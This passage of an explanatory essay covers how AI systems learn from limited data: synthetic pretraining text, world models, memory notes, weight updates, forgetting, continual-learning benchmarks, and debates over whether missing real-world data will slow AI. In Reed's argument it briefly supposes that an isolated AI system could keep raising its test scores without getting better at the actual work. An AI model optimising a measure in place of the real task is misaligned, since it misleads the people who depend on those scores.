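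Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining*, avoided this problem by training the model that generates the new text on the same documents as the model that learns from it. They searched a collection of documents for pairs on similar subjects, such as a scientific paper and a program that implements it. They trained a model to write the second document when given the first, then used it to write new related documents for those throughout the collection. Ordinary pretraining treats documents as unrelated, so it may miss what two of them have in common, whereas a model trained to write one from the other has to learn the idea they share.

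In the experiment, a model trained 20 times on the same 10 billion tokens of real text averaged 47.7% on a set of question-answering tests. Replacing some of the repetition with 75 billion synthetic tokens raised the score by 2.3 points. Training on 200 billion different real tokens instead raised it by 5.5 points, so the synthetic text provided 42% of the benefit of having 20 times as much real text. In a larger experiment it provided 48%, although the comparison model had only about ten times as much real text because the researchers had run out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) gives a later figure of up to 60%.

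Test scores tend to rise with the logarithm of the amount of data. If that holds here, a model with about 3.5 times as much text would get 42% of the gain it would get from 20 times as much (20^0.42 ≈ 3.5), and a model with about six times as much would get 60%. Synthetic text that produces 60% of the gain would therefore replace less than 60% of the missing data.

The synthetic documents also contain mistakes. One original, a review of San Diego coffeehouses, complained that the staff of Café Lestat couldn't make good espresso. The model's version called the café a stand-out and its baristas amazing. A reader could still learn from this version how people write about coffee, but not whether the café is good. In the first experiment, 15% of the synthetic documents contained factual errors, compared with 2% of the real ones. When the model had more real text to learn from, the rate fell to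 9%.

Some improvements require no extra computing. Knoche describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues in which a model first learned to predict patterns on a grid, each produced by a different hidden rule. After 160 million tokens of these patterns, it learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster than a model that started from scratch. It also did better than a model prepared with ten times as much ordinary web text.

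### Whether the limit is an economic choice

Knoche concludes that familiar methods could close most of the remaining gap between language models and people, and that most of these methods require more computing. Language models learn inefficiently, on this view, largely because nobody had a good reason to pay for anything better.

The history of pretraining supports him. New text was so easy to get that developers usually preferred it to training on old text again. This is changing because the computing used for pretraining grows about fourfold a year, while the text on the web grows by only about 3%. If both trends lasted five years, developers would have about a thousand times as much computing but only 16% more text. In *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, Cahn explains that the investment firm Sequoia backed a new laboratory because it considers data efficiency the bottleneck to further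 progress. Sequoia has an interest in praising a company it funds, but its money gives researchers a new reason to work on the problem.

Interaction that takes little compute had the same effect in reinforcement learning. A model that is learning to program can run its code. This gives a perfectly accurate result and usually takes less compute than predicting the result with a large world model, so there is little reason to build one.

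For work where real attempts are slow or expensive, a world model would be much more valuable but also much harder to build. World models have so far succeeded in bounded worlds, where the same rules always apply and a program can observe most of what matters. Even going from one game to many can be difficult. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) reports that UniZero, a world-model program, did well when trained separately on each Atari game but much worse when a single model had to learn several.

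Companies do use world models outside games. Waymo's can generate what a car's cameras and laser sensors would detect, and Tesla trains its driving software in a simulator learned from its customers' videos. Some language model developers simulate the people their models will talk to. Google's medical system AMIE, for example, practised on simulated consultations. Each of these simulations covers only one kind of activity. An assistant that practised running a business would need simulated customers, suppliers and courts, and it isn't clear that anyone can simulate markets and institutions well enough.

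Language models learn much about how the world works in pretraining, but Knoche notes that developers can't cleanly separate this knowledge from the rest of the model and use it to generate practice attempts. He wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had shown a world model general enough to train a language model across everything it does. The Atari results from that autumn don't change this, because they come from programs trained on individual games, and Feigenbaum and colleagues still cite errors in learned simulators as a reason not to use them.

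One commenter on Knoche's essay suggested that a general world model would also have to work on several timescales. Someone planning a journey can decide to take the train to Leeds without thinking about each step to the station. Most world models predict one small action at a time, so simulating a long plan takes a lot of compute and errors can build up.

Driving would be a good test of whether more computing is all that is missing. No general program has learned to drive as a teenager does, from a childhood of varied experience and a few hours of practice, and Byrnes didn't think that cost or the size of a car's computer explained this. Knoche thought there was a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few additions, could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. Two years of driving day and night would be about 17,500 hours, compared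 with the roughly 8 million hours that Waymo's cars have driven. But the program would need over 16 terabytes of memory in every car, more than 1,000 times as much as Tesla's current computer has. Knoche agreed that to learn from as little driving as a teenager does, it would also need a few ideas that researchers don't yet have, especially about how to train a world model that also works in new situations.

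## Learning after deployment

Developers use these methods before they release a model, and its weights then normally stay the same until the next version, however many people use it. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that this makes models much less useful than their test scores suggest, because they don't improve on the job as an employee does.

Patel had spent more than a hundred hours building small tools for his podcast with language models. The tools tidied up automatic transcripts, picked out clips to post online and helped him write essays. These short tasks consist entirely of reading and writing, so they ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results five out of ten. It bothered him more that the results didn't improve. A human editor might start no higher, but she notices what the audience likes, thinks about her mistakes and gets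 steadily better. Patel still paid a person to edit the transcripts because he couldn't teach a model his preferences. He guessed that if AI progress stopped completely, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear.

Patel didn't think better instructions would help much. He imagined a saxophone teacher who sends each pupil away after the first mistake and writes notes for the next, who has never touched a saxophone. Nobody would learn to play by reading the notes, however good they became. Reinforcement learning lets a model practise, but someone has to build a practice environment for each small part of the job, whereas his human editors learned without one.

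Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, replied in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* that much of this was a "Skill Issue", meaning that Patel could have used his tools better. Patel had noticed that a model gave bad suggestions for the first four paragraphs of an essay, gave good ones once it had seen his rewrites, and gave bad ones again in the next session. Mowshowitz asked why he didn't save some of these rewrites and start every session with them. Patel had also complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, undid improvements it had worked out with him, because its summary of the session left out the reasons for them. Mowshowitz suggested writing the reasons in comments beside the code, as human programmers do, though he didn't know whether this worked yet.

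Both suggestions are sensible for knowledge that someone can write down or illustrate. Mowshowitz said he was confident that with enough work he could program a robot to play the saxophone. But that would take an engineer a long time, and Patel's complaint was that models need this sort of help while employees mostly don't.

Mowshowitz also pointed out that people are expensive to train. Many employees don't make a profit for their employer for years, and an American doctor needs medical school and a residency after college. Hardly any company had invested that much in teaching a model one job, partly because a better model would soon come out.

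Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whose reply Mowshowitz quotes, thought people learn at work mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which is much like reinforcement learning. Models do this less well because they are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each adjustment. He thought both were differences of degree and were already shrinking. He also doubted that learning on the job was usually the main problem. Models in 2025 that failed at a programming task that takes a person three hours typically failed because they got confused, and knowing the company better wouldn't have helped.

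### What stays in the context

A deployed system can keep what it learns in its context, in stored notes or in its weights. The context is the easiest place, because a correction in one message can affect everything after it.

Leading models in 2026 typically have a context of about a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, a person takes about three weeks to hear and read that much. But an agent, a model that carries out a long task by itself, may fill its context in an afternoon with error messages, search results and its own reasoning.

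When the context is nearly full, many systems replace the older part with a summary, a process developers call compaction. Anything the summary leaves out is lost, as Patel found with Claude Code. But some models make better use of a summary than of the longer record. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* describes a test in which models play a long board game. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction began at 250,000 tokens than when it began near the model's limit, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

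However long the context is, a new session starts without it.

### Notes and retrieved memory

A system can carry information over to the next session by writing notes in a file. If there are too many notes to read each time, a program can search them and give the system only those that seem relevant. Mem0, a popular memory program, extracts short statements from the conversation, stores them, and retrieves the ones that most closely match the current task.

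A system that learns by keeping notes has to write down the right things. Generality Labs, a company that audits AI tests, examined the notes that models took while playing Epoch AI's board game. It found that the models left contradictions uncorrected and often filled their notes with anecdotes instead of strategy. A person who had taken such notes would probably remember playing the game and could correct them, but a model that no longer has the game in its context has only the notes.

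A correct note can still do harm when the system applies it to the wrong task. A note to round prices to whole pounds might fix one program and break the next. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, measured this with agents that repaired faulty code over 12 rounds. Limiting the agent to notes from the same family of tasks raised its average score from 0.713 to 0.816, even though the notes themselves did not change. In 27 further runs with a Qwen model, separate memories beat a shared memory by 0.063 and beat an agent that never updated its memory by 0.055, so the shared memory did slightly worse than no updates at all.

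Notes from other tasks can also help. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) tested coding agents on six sets of problems and found that memories from the other sets raised their scores. General insights helped most. This is consistent with Cheng and colleagues' result, since advice such as "run the tests before you submit" is useful almost everywhere, while a record of one repair may mislead an agent facing a different fault. Other researchers have found that misleading memories do the most damage on problems the agent can't already solve.

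### Changing the weights

Knowledge in the weights is available in every session and takes up no room in the context. The model copies Hinton describes can also pool it. Fine-tuning a model on what it has just read or done is the obvious way to add such knowledge, but this often teaches the model very little.

In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT found that fine-tuning a Qwen model with 7 billion weights on a short passage taught it little. They tested the model with questions about the passage, without letting it see the text. It answered 32.7% correctly before fine-tuning, from what it already knew, and 33.5% afterwards.

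They then tried a method they call SEAL, which has the model write its own study material:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it. Given the rule that invoices above £10,000 need a second signature, it might write that an invoice for £12,000 needs two signatures and one for £9,000 needs only one.
2. The researchers fine-tune a copy of the model on the passage and these statements.
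3. The copy answers questions without seeing the passage. Its score is the reward for the list.
4. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of lists that earned high rewards.

Fine-tuning on the model's first attempts at such lists raised its score to 39.7%. After reinforcement learning taught it to write better lists, its score reached 47.0%, slightly higher than with lists written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. This fits how Huszár says a developer would teach a model a rule, by collecting many sentences that illustrate it, but here the model wrote the sentences itself.

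SEAL has two drawbacks common to many ways of updating weights. It takes a lot of computation, because the researchers have to train a copy of the model to evaluate each list. The model also got worse at answering questions about earlier passages as it learned new ones.

This second problem is called catastrophic forgetting. Each weight in a network contributes to many skills, and fine-tuning moves it in whichever direction improves the model's output on the new examples. If a weight matters for both invoices and French grammar, fine-tuning only on invoices can damage the model's French. Developers can mix in old training data, but then they have to retrain the model on a lot of old material to teach it something small. *CGL*, which presents a training method for agents that operate apps, names forgetting and slow adaptation as the main faults of earlier methods. The problem is pressing for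 these agents because apps keep changing.

In 2025, Jessy Lin and colleagues reduced forgetting by choosing which weights to change. Their model has a memory layer, a large table of slots, and uses only a few of the slots for each token. When a new fact arrives, the method records which slots the model uses to process it, then updates only those that are important for the fact and rarely used for ordinary text.

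Researchers taught a model new facts and then tested it on general knowledge questions. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered its score by 89%, and training a small adapter lowered it by 71%. Updating only chosen slots in the model's memory layers lowered it by 11%, and the model learned the new facts just as well. However, the method requires a model with memory layers, and a fact is easier to separate from a model's other knowledge than a skill such as editing, which draws on much of what the model knows.

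Skills may need a method closer to SDPO, in which a model that has seen feedback teaches a copy of itself that hasn't. In 2026 Idan Shenfeld and colleagues, some of whom had worked on SDPO, replaced the feedback with a worked example. The model attempts a task without the example, and training moves its probabilities closer to those it would give if it could see the example. Because the model learns from its own attempts, its weights need to change less than if it imitated someone else's writing. Shenfeld and colleagues report that the model learned new tasks better than with ordinary fine-tuning, forgot less and could acquire several skills one after another. But SDPO's gains largely disappeared when Adhinarta and colleagues tested it on new programming problems, so this method also needs to be tested on new problems.

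When several copies learn different tasks, a developer also has to combine their weight changes, and simple averaging can cancel out what each copy has learned. *Agent-Dice* (2026) describes a way to merge updates that gives more influence to the changes they share. In tests, agents that used apps and software tools retained their skills well, and the method needed little extra computing.

### Whether forgetting is curable

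Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, thinks researchers already have the main ideas they need to prevent catastrophic forgetting. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he calls it "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation, an algorithm from his group at the University of Alberta. He and Javed, his former student, have started a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continually from their own experience.

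Continual backpropagation trains a network in the usual way but also estimates how much each unit contributes to the network's output. It periodically replaces a few of the units with the lowest estimates with new ones that have random incoming weights. Their outgoing weights start at zero, so a new unit doesn't disturb what the network already does. The algorithm also protects new units from replacement for a while, because they need time to become useful.

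The main evidence comes from a paper that Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2024. They trained networks on thousands of tasks in sequence, each of which required distinguishing two kinds of picture. With ordinary backpropagation, accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early on to 77% by the 2,000th task, about the same as a network with no hidden layers. Networks trained with continual backpropagation kept learning new tasks well.

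That experiment measured plasticity, a network's ability to keep learning new things. It didn't test whether the network remembered the first task after the 2,000th. A network could have perfect plasticity and no memory, so the result only indirectly supports a claim about forgetting. But the scores that identify useless units could also be used to protect useful ones. In 2024, Mohamed Elsayed and Rupam Mahmood, also at Alberta, developed a method of this kind that changes useful weights less and perturbs the others. It reduced both forgetting and loss of plasticity in fairly small networks.

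Results in harder environments are less encouraging. Researchers tested continual backpropagation in a version of Agar.io, an online game in which players grow by swallowing smaller ones and the game never resets. Neither it nor two similar methods performed well. Sutton may still be right that forgetting is preventable, but showing this convincingly would require a large model that learned a long series of jobs and could still do the first.

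### How much experience adds

A test of learning on the job has to separate what a system learns during the test from what it already knew. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, do this by running each system twice, once with its earlier experience and once with a fresh start before every problem:

gain = (reward with experience − reward without it) / (maximum reward − reward without it)

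If a system scores 0.40 out of 1 without experience and 0.55 with it, it has achieved a quarter of the possible gain.

The test has six series of problems, each with something to discover. In one, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The table and column names are deliberately obscure, and some prices are in cents while others are in dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and it earns more if it uses fewer. An agent that remembers how the database works should soon need very few queries. Halfway through, the names and formats change, so part of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

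| How the system remembers | Model | Share of possible gain | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30 |
| Claude Code, with compaction | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $39 |
| Retrieved memories (Mem0) | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18 |
| Whole conversation in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18 |
| Whole conversation in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% | $50 |
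| Model's own notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $32 |
| Playbook updated after each problem (ACE) | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $63 |
| Model's own notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the conversation works better than special memory systems, but their results only partly support this. The full conversation helped Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 more than the notepads did, and it helped GPT-5.4 more than the playbook did. But Mem0 did as well as the full conversation with GPT-5.4, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained slightly more with a notepad (9.4%) than with the full conversation (6.2%). The margins of error are also wide, at 9 points either way for GPT-5.4 with the full conversation.

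The averages hide large differences between tasks. When Sonnet 4.6 forecast furniture sales, by the third problem it was doing much better with experience than without it, and it stayed ahead. Experience hardly helped it predict patients' survival in a series of medical studies, apparently because chance correlations misled it. A common failure in the database task was that a model formed a wrong belief early and kept it even after feedback showed that its answers were wrong.

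Systems also differed in how much they carried over when conditions changed. Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the best at reusing old knowledge in a new situation, but it was slower to adapt. GPT-5.4 with the full conversation learned quickly from new problems but reused almost nothing from the old situation.

In late November 2026, the leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* still listed only models from that spring or earlier. Snorkel AI was still working on a comparison with people. Without one, nobody can say whether 25% is a poor score, because an expert might score well below 100% on 20 confusing medical studies. The test hasn't yet included any system that updates its weights.

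A test can also make an agent with a good memory look useless if earlier tasks contain nothing that would help with later ones. *AgentCL*, by Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, therefore compares two kinds of task series, both involving coding, online research and reasoning about language. In the controlled series, later tasks can reuse solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. In the ordinary series, the tasks simply follow one another. Different memory designs gave similar results in the ordinary series, where gains were often small and memory sometimes made the agent worse. The controlled series showed much more clearly which designs could learn something new and reuse it. *ContinualSkillBench*, which arranges 100 connected tasks in each of five subjects, found that doing them in order generally helped, but by very different amounts for different models and subjects.

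The best evidence on newer models comes from Epoch AI's tests with the board game *Earthborne Rangers*. A player explores a wilderness and can complete up to 21 objectives in a session that takes an experienced person two to four hours. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) reported that models' scores stayed flat over as many as 30 sessions. The models kept making the same tactical mistakes and explored few strategies. They could choose from 32 broad types of card deck, but some used the same type in every practice game.

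Epoch AI later measured learning by comparing a model's best score in the last two games of a ten-game run with its best score in a two-game run. In July the difference was zero or negative. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives in the ten-game run in one version of the test, and other leading models completed two or three more. The improvement came with better notes. GPT-6 Astra's average score was higher than the median of a group of human players, and it occasionally matched the best of them. So Patel's description of models as never improving with practice was roughly right for this game in the summer but wrong by the autumn.

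### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, comes closer to directly measuring how much a system learns from each interaction. It is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions. The player has to find out what each action does, what the goal is and how to reach it. Later levels build on earlier ones, and ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* treats carrying lessons from one level to the next as continual learning.

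About 500 members of the public tried the games first. For each level, the human baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. A model scores well only if it completes the levels without using many more actions than that.

The first scores were very low, at 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 (*ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*). In July, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The Decoder reported that the official setup discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so the model had to rely on the notes it had written. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and a compacted history, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

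ARC Prize replied that it gave every company's model the same conditions to keep the comparison fair. It now publishes results both for this standard setup and for one in which a model can use its developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored at most 62.7% with only its own notes and 99.9% when the memory features let it keep its reasoning. Memory mattered more than how long the model thought, since Astra scored 96.7% with the memory features even at its lowest reasoning effort.

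Several companies' latest scores in ARC Prize's *Results* are close to 100%. The standard scores that *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives for three of the newest models are still much lower.

| Model | Only its own notes | Best listed score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

With its memory features, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models could complete the games. In these games, a digital mind learned more from each interaction than a typical person who finished the same level. This is strong evidence for Hinton's claim that a pretrained model can match people on a new task.

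The comparison somewhat favors the model, because Astra can reason at length before acting, while a person can press a button just to see what happens. The person may therefore use more actions without being a worse learner. Astra's best run cost about $19,000 in computing. The games also have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. In the database task, by contrast, the rules change halfway through, and a client's preferences can change without notice.

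Astra's weights don't change while it plays, so other copies don't benefit from its experience unless someone gives them its notes.

### A rule told once

Huszár's example was a person who hears a rule about apples and oranges once and can then apply it in new situations. The best current models can do this within a session. In ARC-AGI-3, they discover unstated rules and apply them in later levels, which is harder than following a stated rule. They may still fail if they have already settled on a different belief, or if the session gets so long that a summary omits the rule.

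In a later session, a model can apply the rule only if the system has saved it and supplies it again. The most relevant test is *MetaClaw* (2026), which simulates 44 workdays with 934 questions for an agent that works with files and commands. The user's feedback changes the office rules that the agent has to follow. The MetaClaw system turns failures into written instructions that it can use at once, and updates an adapter while the user is away. With both, the accuracy of the model Kimi K2.5 rose from 21.4% to 40.6%. Feedback from one day therefore helped on later days, although the agent still got most of the questions wrong. The questions also test many other abilities, so the result doesn't show how often a model forgets a rule that the user stated only once.

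Huszár's point about the weights still holds. In Zweiger and colleagues' experiment, training on a passage alone raised the model's score by less than one point. Developers no longer have to collect illustrations of a rule by hand, because the model can write them, but training on them takes computing power and may damage the model's other knowledge. A company that wants 10,000 copies of an assistant to follow a new rule about invoices would do better to put the rule in a file that every copy reads.

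## Experience that only the world can supply

A better way to learn cannot make up for missing information. Even a model that could learn any rule from one sentence and never forget it would need someone to state the rule, or a chance to discover it. Nobody can tell it which of two new drugs works better before a trial has compared them, or how many people will buy a product before it goes on sale.

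### Reed's argument

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Tom Reed (2026) makes the fullest case that this limit will hold AI back. He argues that AI systems confined to a data centre could not become superhuman at most kinds of work, no matter how good they became at AI research.

Reed's first premise is that skill needs practice. Models can outscore law graduates on the bar exam but come nowhere near doing a lawyer's job, and Reed thinks this is because models get good at whatever they can practise. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds practice environments for reinforcement learning. The company says an engineer spends a week building one environment to fix one failure in a leading model. If skill spread easily from one task to another, developers wouldn't have to fix failures one at a time.

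The small Qwen model whose chemistry training hardly helped it in other subjects fits this picture. GPT-6 Astra fits less well, because it quickly learned the ARC-AGI-3 games without having practised them. Practice still seems necessary, but a strong model may need only a little and may be able to get it while doing the task.

Reed's next premise is that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most work. The internet contains a great deal of writing about most jobs but few records of anyone doing them. Programming is the main exception, because the code programmers produce is also a record of their work. "There is no Github for closing a Series B," Reed writes, referring to a website where programmers share code and a round of fundraising for young companies. He compares current training to teaching AlphaZero from chess commentary instead of chess games. He also says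 that Claude writes good advice about the card game Dominion but doesn't play it well. Dominion is an awkward example for him because its rules are fixed, so a program could practise it against itself millions of times, which isn't possible with a fundraising round.

He then argues that sample efficiency can't solve the problem, because the data for most tasks doesn't exist. Even a system that needed a thousandth as much data as today's models would need some. Reed asks how well models would program if the internet had never existed, and guesses that teaching them would have taken tens of billions of hours of human work. He thinks most other work is now where programming would have been without the internet.

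But his guess depends on how efficiently models learn. Ten billion hours is a year's work for about five million people. If models needed a thousandth as much data, 5,000 people could supply it in a year, and a large company could hire that many. Sample efficiency becomes useful as soon as somebody starts to record the work, since it is useless only when there is no data.

Reed's last premise is that developers can't simulate the missing practice, and he gives two reasons. One is that a system improving itself in isolation has to rely on tests, which are imperfect substitutes for the work. His example is SWE-bench, a set of programming problems where the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept. His title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An isolated system might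 raise its scores for years without getting any better at the jobs.

Reed's other reason is that the outcome of much work depends on what other people want, which they reveal only by what they do. He takes the idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Information about how a market will respond to a new product, for example, doesn't exist until the product is on sale. Reed compares this to playing Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning for each session, but his plan is useless about five minutes into the game.

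People's responses are partly predictable. A shopkeeper doesn't need a trial to know that doubling a price will reduce sales. A simulator that had learned from past sales could predict this much, but the rest would have to be learned from trials in the shop. Reed doesn't estimate how large the unpredictable part is, and it must vary a lot, from small for a new flavour of crisps to very large for a new kind of company.

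He acknowledges that an AI company could build its own factories or pay workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. He counts this as contact with the economy too, because it would be slow and expensive. He also credits Herbie Bradley, whose posts influenced the essay, with the point that jobs may change as companies adopt AI, so recordings of people doing them would go out of date.

### A world bigger than any simulator

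Sutton and Javed, the founders of Oak Lab, start from a more general premise, which they call the "big world hypothesis". As Sequoia Capital summarises it, the world is vastly more complex than any agent or simulator, so anything an agent learns is an approximation that it must keep updating. Sutton and Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake".

One reason to believe the hypothesis is that the world contains other agents. If a thousand companies use AI systems to set prices, a system could predict the market exactly only by simulating all the other systems, each as complex as itself, as well as the companies' customers. A larger computer doesn't help a company for long, because its competitors can buy larger ones too.

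An approximation can still be very useful. A weather model is far simpler than the atmosphere but predicts the next few days quite well, as long as forecasters keep giving it new measurements. Synthetic text and imperfect simulators have also helped models learn more from limited data. The big world hypothesis is a good reason for a system to keep learning after deployment, but it doesn't establish how often the system needs new data from the world. For many tasks, it may seldom need any.

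### Forethought's reply

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, answers objections of this kind in *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It agrees that current methods would need far too much data to learn every job, but expects AI systems that are very good at AI research to invent a better learning algorithm first and then use it to learn the jobs.

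The reply depends on distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. A network trained only on chess can't play Go, but the AlphaZero algorithm trained a separate network for each game. The Transformer, the type of network used in current language models, began as a design for text but also works for images, audio and robot control. Human learning evolved for life on the savanna, and people have used it to learn string theory. So an algorithm developed in a data centre may be good at learning jobs in the outside world, even if the networks trained there are bad at them.

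This also answers Reed's doubt that isolated AI researchers could develop a good algorithm for continual learning, since, unlike evolution, they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on. Forethought proposes that they develop an algorithm on some digital tasks, such as coding and mathematics, and then test it on very different ones, such as the online game World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and badly designed government computer systems. They would also have a few real-world tasks to check it on. An algorithm that coped with all of these would probably cope with many jobs.

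But an algorithm that transfers to a new task may not learn it efficiently. EfficientZero V2 easily beat people at some Atari games but made no progress at Freeway, where rewards are rare. Nearly all of Forethought's digital test tasks give quick feedback, so an algorithm might do well on all of them and still be poor at learning from a decision whose result arrives three years later.

Forethought's other main point is that recordings of work could accumulate quickly. If 1,000 people in a given job recorded their screens and wore head cameras for four months, the result would be about 300 years of experience:

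1,000 people × 1/3 year ≈ 333 years

At 40 hours a week, that is about 700,000 hours, or eight full careers. If AI systems learned from experience as efficiently as people do, that should be plenty for most common jobs, and it largely answers Reed's claim that the data can't be obtained. Skills specific to one position take longer to learn. Forethought expects an AI system to learn them by shadowing the person who holds the position, as an apprentice does.

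The 333 years, however, consist of 1,000 separate four-month stretches, none of which shows a year-long project from beginning to end. Someone who recorded drug developers this way would see the first months of many projects and the last months of many others, but could not tell which early decision led to which late result unless the companies' files connected them.

Recordings also show only what people did. If every shop in the sample charged £5 for a sandwich, the videos don't show how many sandwiches would have sold at £7. Somebody has to charge £7 to find out, so Reed's point about markets mostly still holds under Forethought's plan. This limit matters most when an AI system has to do something new, which is what a superhuman system would be for, and least when it only has to learn a job that people already do well, in the same way they do it.

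### Slow, rare and withheld feedback

The remaining obstacles differ in what could overcome them, depending on whether the feedback is slow, rare or withheld.

Feedback is slow when the result takes a long time to appear. A trial that measures how many patients are alive after five years takes five years, however intelligent the person or machine that reads the results. A programme of research therefore takes

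total time = number of successive rounds × time per round

A better learner can reduce the number of trials needed. A programme of four successive three-year trials takes 12 years, while a researcher who needs only two finishes in six. Even a perfect learner would take at least three years if it needed one trial.

Running experiments side by side can also help. In the game of guessing a number out of 1,024, ten helpers could ask all ten yes-or-no questions in one round, because each number can be written as ten binary digits and each helper can ask about one of them. This works because the player can plan all ten questions in advance. A chemist who needs to see why one drug failed before designing the next can't plan all the experiments that way.

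Researchers can sometimes use an early sign, such as whether a tumour shrinks, instead of waiting for the final result. This saves years if the early sign predicts survival. If it doesn't, the sign is one of the misleading tests Reed warns about.

Some feedback comes only from rare events, such as wars and company mergers. Suppose that a senior manager takes part in a merger once in 20 years. Forethought's 333 years of recordings would then include about 17 mergers, most of them only in part. A major war is harder to capture because it happens to everyone at once. If one breaks out every 30 years on average, the chance of recording its beginning within four months is about 1%, whether 1,000 people wear cameras or a million do. Extra copies help with mergers but not with wars. How much a system learns from each event matters most when events are this rare. History books add more cases, but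 they mostly describe events rather than record the decisions people faced.

Withheld feedback already exists, but its owner won't share it. For example, a firm's records of which customers left, and why, might give it an advantage over its competitors. Forethought notes that AI companies currently win business customers by promising never to train on their data. It suggests that an AI company could buy the data for more than the firm's expected future profits, because a system trained on that data would be worth far more across the whole economy than to one firm. The AI company could perhaps pay with its own shares. Alternatively, it could train a separate model that works only for that firm.

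Forethought thinks the second kind of deal is more likely to succeed, but it would undo much of Hinton's advantage. If 10,000 copies each learn a thousandth of what a person would and pool all their weight changes, together they learn as much as ten people. But if the copies are split evenly among 100 firms and can pool only within each firm, each firm's model learns a tenth as much as one person (100 × 1/1,000).

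Forethought accepts that firms may distrust AI companies, that employees may resist training their replacements, and that the law may delay some uses of customer data. It expects competition to weaken this resistance, because a firm that refuses will struggle once a rival has adopted AI. A government ministry or a monopoly would face much less of this pressure.

### How much experience robots have

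Robotics shows how fast developers can gather experience that nobody had recorded. *How to Train Your Robot* (Potter, 2026) contrasts an estimated 300 trillion tokens of good text with the lack of any comparable public stock of robot data. Dream Labs' *Zero-Shot to New Robots* (2026) describes a vicious circle in which people won't buy a robot until it is useful, but it can't become useful without data from robots in use. Cars avoided this problem because people bought them to drive manually, and their driving produced the data.

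The traditional way to collect robot training data is teleoperation, in which a person moves a robot's arms by remote control while a computer records the camera images and the position of each joint. A model then learns to predict the person's next movement from the camera images. The recordings suit the robot exactly, but each one requires a robot and an operator. Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching. As Potter understands it, only a fraction of the recordings are useful.

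Many companies now record people instead. Generalist AI trained its GEN-1 model on half a million hours of data from people who did manual tasks while wearing pincers that recorded their movements and surroundings, according to the news story *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability*. Xiaomi (2026) used 100,000 hours of recordings made without a robot, but only 7,200 hours from its own robots in real homes. Dyna Robotics (2026) used more than a million hours of first-person video.

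| Developer | Source of the experience | Hours | Years of waking life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna Robotics | First-person video of people | 1,000,000 | 170 |
| Generalist AI | People wearing pincers | 500,000 | 86 |
| Xiaomi | Movements recorded without a robot | 100,000 | 17 |
| Xiaomi | Robots in real homes | 7,200 | 1.2 |

Generalist AI's half a million hours is close to the 700,000 that Forethought's 1,000 workers would produce, so recording on that scale is practical. With current algorithms, robots trained on that much data are good at some short tasks and unreliable at longer ones. Robotics and Automation News (2026) reports that GEN-1 succeeded 99% of the time on certain tasks after about an hour of robot data for each. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the latest model from Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots,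 completed 56% of trials that involved tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. A version trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%.

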